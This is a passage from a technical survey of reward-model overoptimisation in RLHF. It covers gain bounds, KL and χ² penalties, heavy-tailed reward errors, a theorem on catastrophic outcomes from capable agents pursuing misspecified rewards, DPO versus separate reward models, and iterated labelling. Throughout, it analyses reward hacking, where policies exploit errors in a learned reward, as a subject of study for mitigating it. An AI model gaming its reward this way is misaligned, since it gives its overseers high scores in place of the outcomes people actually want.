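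2. **The data limit.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The data give no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM draws from the bell curve. If Z is the largest amount by which any of them exceeds the mean (or zero), then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of the exponentials for the separate draws. Averaging and choosing t as before gives s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

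This limit holds for any way of fitting the reward, and also when people choose noisily according to the Bradley–Terry model. To show that it is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a set of √(2M) responses, which gives a full ranking when labels are exact. For large M and K, the gain is then at least about

$$s\,\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

With 100,000 comparisons, p = 1 and no KL limit, the two formulas give 4.9 and 3.5 standard deviations.

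So more comparisons help very slowly. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises it by 40%. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, raises it by 22%.

Aouad and colleagues recommend that the limit K grow like log(pM). Multiplying the comparisons by 500 then adds 6.2 nats to the limit, and doubling them adds 0.7. Their construction requires only half of these increases because it depends on √M, so the theory doesn't determine the exact rate. It also doesn't give a starting value, because nobody knows p for a real system. A developer would have to find a good limit at one dataset size and adjust it from there.

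The theorem also doesn't show that a larger K does harm. In its construction, the learned reward is the best estimate given the data, so the true gain levels off as K rises but never falls. The warning against a larger K comes from experiments like those of Gao and colleagues, where the learned reward was a worse estimate than the data allowed.

### Testing the formula

In their own experiment, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. They varied M from 600 to 300,000. They optimised against each learned reward, using either best-of-N sampling or reweighting by the exponential of the reward, and increased the optimisation until the gold score peaked. They then fitted four curves to the peaks, each with two adjustable constants. The table gives the share of variation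 that each curve explained in some of the tests.

| Learned reward, labels and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact, best-of-N | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 95.1% | 95.4% | 77.5% | 53.7% |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 96.3% | 95.7% | 74.3% | 51.1% |
| 4 billion, exact, reweighting | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

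The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, and log M fits slightly better with noisy labels and the smallest model. The choice between these two matters only moderately for planning, because a second 500-fold increase in M would add as much gain as the first under log M and 77% as much under √(log M).

The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. The curve therefore shows the effect of covering more prompts, and adding comparisons on the same prompts might have a different effect. The fits describe the height of the peak, not the recommended growth of K.

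In both studies, the gold standard is a model. If it overrates long answers, a learned reward that copies this fault is counted as accurate, and the gold score keeps rising as the answers get longer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Quality as judged by people could therefore peak earlier than the gold score does.

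### Finding the peak with human labels

People can compare the policy with the reference policy at several points during training and use the formula for reinforcement learning to help estimate where the peak lies. Suppose the policy wins 66% of comparisons at both 4 and 16 nats, 16 points above an even split. Putting x = 2 and x = 4 into the formula gives a = 12 and b = 5.8, so the win rate should peak at about 67%, near 9 nats.

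Stopping at 4 nats would lose only about one point here. Curves are flat near a peak, so stopping slightly early loses little, while optimising further can make rare errors larger.

### When a KL limit fails

A KL limit bounds the damage only if extremely high learned rewards are rare enough under the reference policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when errors in the learned reward are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average learned reward, an arbitrarily small KL divergence and almost no gain in true reward. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of an error larger than t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct).

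1. Pick a high threshold t, and let q be the chance that the reference policy's output scores above it.
2. Raise that chance to c/t, for some fixed c, without changing the relative odds of outputs on the same side of the threshold.
3. The average learned reward rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of outputs now scores at least t.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × log(1/q). With a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so this cost shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.
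5. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, its average can't change much when the KL divergence is tiny. Nearly all of the increase in learned reward is therefore error.

The table shows what it takes to raise the average learned reward by about 10. The chance of a score above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) |
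|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

Under a heavy tail, the usual objective has no best policy, because a policy can always raise the learned reward while adding almost nothing to the KL penalty. Training might not find such policies, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow. A reward with an upper limit avoids the problem, but it can misrepresent what people want when extreme outcomes matter, as they do for a system that trades shares.

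Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chatbot roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with very high scores, but the best one was so unlikely under the chatbot that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is fairly good evidence that these two models' scores don't have heavy tails, although no search can cover all possible strings.

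Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the learned reward's errors depend on the response's quality. They prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors are independent of the true reward, neither is heavy-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit.

A small example shows why it matters whether the error in the learned reward is independent of the true reward. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Mediocre responses, those with true rewards between −1 and 1, have errors with standard deviation 2, and all other responses have no error. A learned reward of 10 then almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large error, since a true reward of 10 is far rarer. However high the learned reward must be for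 a response to be selected, the average true reward never exceeds about 1. The paper puts the limit at 0, but it is 1, because mediocre responses with higher true rewards are more likely to reach a high learned reward. The learned reward is right on average at every level of true reward, yet selecting strongly on it brings almost no further benefit.

### A penalty that is harder to evade

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. This divergence is the average of (r − 1)² over the reference policy's outputs, where r is an output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Squaring makes the penalty very large when a rare output becomes common. A χ² limit of 1 would hold the response with a reference probability of 0.01% to about 1% of replies,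 compared with 16% for a KL limit of 1 nat. In the heavy-tailed example, the χ² divergence rises from about 10,000 to 10 million as the threshold rises, while the KL divergence falls towards zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ over the reference policy's behaviour. They call it reward hacking when optimisation makes the true reward lower than the reference policy's. With one response per prompt, it is easy to see how a χ² penalty prevents this. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. The learned reward equals ρ times the true reward plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). Moving to the new policy can change the average remainder by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so

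$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\text{learned gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

When the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, a learned gain of 0.9 at χ² = 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.38, but a learned gain of 1.1 at χ² = 4 does not guarantee any true gain. In practice, nobody can measure this correlation without the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend applying the penalty to the states a policy reaches and the actions it takes there, instead of only to its choice of action in each state. A small change in action can lead to very different states. If a car turns onto the wrong road once and then drives normally, nearly all its actions match the reference policy's, but it ends up in places the reference policy never visits. The two penalties are equivalent if we treat a chatbot's whole response as one action.

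Penalising the states a policy reaches gave a higher true reward than penalising its actions in all four settings tested: traffic control, a simulated pandemic, blood glucose control and RLHF. The χ² version of the state penalty often did better than the KL version and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. Estimating how often a policy reaches each state requires training an additional network, so the method is more complicated than an ordinary KL penalty.

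### When optimisation ends in catastrophe

In the model of Aouad and colleagues, optimising a useless reward does no harm, because an arbitrary response is as good on average as one from the reference policy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study a setting where the starting point is much better than a typical outcome that a powerful agent could bring about. A robot with random controls falls over and lies still, but a very capable robot pursuing a random goal might rearrange the world to achieve it. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold, which lies between the value of the starting point and that of a typical achievable outcome.

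Their main theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. To stay above the threshold, the learned reward must contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p_{\max}}\;\mathrm{KL}(v \,\|\, u)$$

bits of information about the true reward. Here v is the safety threshold, and u is slightly above the average result of pursuing an uninformed goal. KL(v‖u) compares two coins that land heads with those probabilities. The remaining term, p_max, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over possible environments.

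If v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the KL term is 2.3 bits. If even the most attainable outcome is possible in only one environment in a million, the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each comparison between two outputs provides at most one bit, so getting that many bits would take at least 2.3 million comparisons.

To see why the two terms multiply, suppose that only one of a million groups of outcomes will be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. The reward must then put a good outcome at the top of nearly every group. Learning about one group doesn't help with another, because the theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent.

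That assumption is very strong, since people's judgements about one power cut tell us a lot about the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes with the same reward and argue that the number of bits remains huge. But their argument assumes that all outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments. If a broad group such as "the agent shuts itself down" were always attainable, p_max would be 1 and the theorem would require only 2.3 bits. The number of bits also includes what a model learns about human values from ordinary text. The theorem therefore describes a way extreme optimisation could fail, but it gives no estimate of how many comparisons a real system needs.

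A second theorem supports limited optimisation. If the best uninformed policies are not always equally good, then some learned reward with a strong enough KL penalty produces a policy that does better than the best uninformed policy, however little information the designer can provide. The theorem doesn't establish how strong the penalty must be.

### A separate reward model or DPO

Developers who choose DPO don't train a separate reward model, so they can't optimise one reward to different degrees. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with training a separate reward model, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The two approaches give the same results if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the best policy. The results can differ if either model is too limited to do so.

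Suppose people compare a cautious and a direct reply to each of two prompts. The cautious reply's true reward is 10 higher than the direct reply's on the first prompt and 2 lower on the second. The reference policy gives each reply half the time, and β = 1. The table gives the average true reward relative to always giving the direct reply.

| What the models can tell apart | Method | Cautious on prompt 1 | Cautious on prompt 2 | Average true reward |
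|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both can tell the prompts apart | Either | over 99.99% | 12% | 4.88 |
| Only the reward model can | Separate reward model | 98% | 98% | 3.93 |
| Only the reward model can | DPO | 56% | 56% | 2.24 |
| Only the policy can | Separate reward model | 56% | 56% | 2.24 |
| Only the policy can | DPO | over 99.99% | 12% | 4.88 |

When the policy is the weak part, a separate reward model still learns that caution matters more on the first prompt than directness does on the second, while DPO only matches the overall 56% rate of choosing caution. If the reward model is the weak part instead, it misses this difference between the prompts, and no policy trained on it can recover it.

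If the reward model and the policy are both too limited, either RLHF or DPO can do better. The two perform equally well if the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the policy can imply. In that case, a version of DPO that collects comparisons of the current policy's responses can outperform both.

Shi and colleagues argue that when the policy and the reward model are the same size, the policy's limits are more likely to cause problems than the reward model's. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while a policy trained with DPO has to predict at every token how the possible continuations will turn out. This favours a separate reward model, unless it is much smaller than the policy.

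They also show that a separate reward model can need less data than DPO when only k of d features affect the true reward. With n comparisons, the reward model's error is at most about √(k log d / n), while DPO's is at least about d/n. If 10 of 4,096 features matter, and ignoring constants, the first bound is lower than the second only below roughly 200,000 comparisons. With more comparisons, we can't tell from these bounds which method is better.

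### Collecting new labels during training

Developers can use online RLHF, which alternates between training the policy and collecting new comparisons, instead of choosing one stopping point. This makes errors in the learned reward easier to see, because responses that the new policy favours appear in more comparisons. A response that the reference policy gives 0.01% of the time appears in about one pair in 5,000. If the new policy gives it 16% of the time, it appears in 29% of pairs. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also treats coverage of possible responses as the main limit on what a fixed dataset can achieve.

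Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that splitting the same total distance x into k rounds would add b·x·log k to the gold score, assuming that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances from each round add together. The prediction implies that relabelling doesn't remove the part of the loss caused by random noise.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. After one round of labels, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high KL. Overoptimisation shrank but didn't disappear, and the improvement slowed after the third round.

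Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest comparisons also prevented the collapse, so the benefit came partly from fresh labels, not just more labels. Restarting each round from the original policy was most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, the policy often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward. Developers should therefore keep the original policy and use an overoptimised one mainly as a source of informative comparisons.

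Collecting new labels during training can also reduce how many are needed. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, update the reward model and the policy as people's choices arrive, and use the reward model's uncertainty to guide which responses people compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary RLHF trained on a fixed set of 200,000. Extrapolating from their results, they expect a million labels to match a billion.

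The theorem of Aouad and colleagues doesn't limit such methods, because it assumes that developers choose all the pairs in advance. It does help show how much the saving matters. If the gain from a fixed dataset is proportional to √(log M), going from 20,000 to 200,000 labels raises the gain by only about 11%, so a tenfold saving in labels can correspond to a fairly small improvement in the policy.
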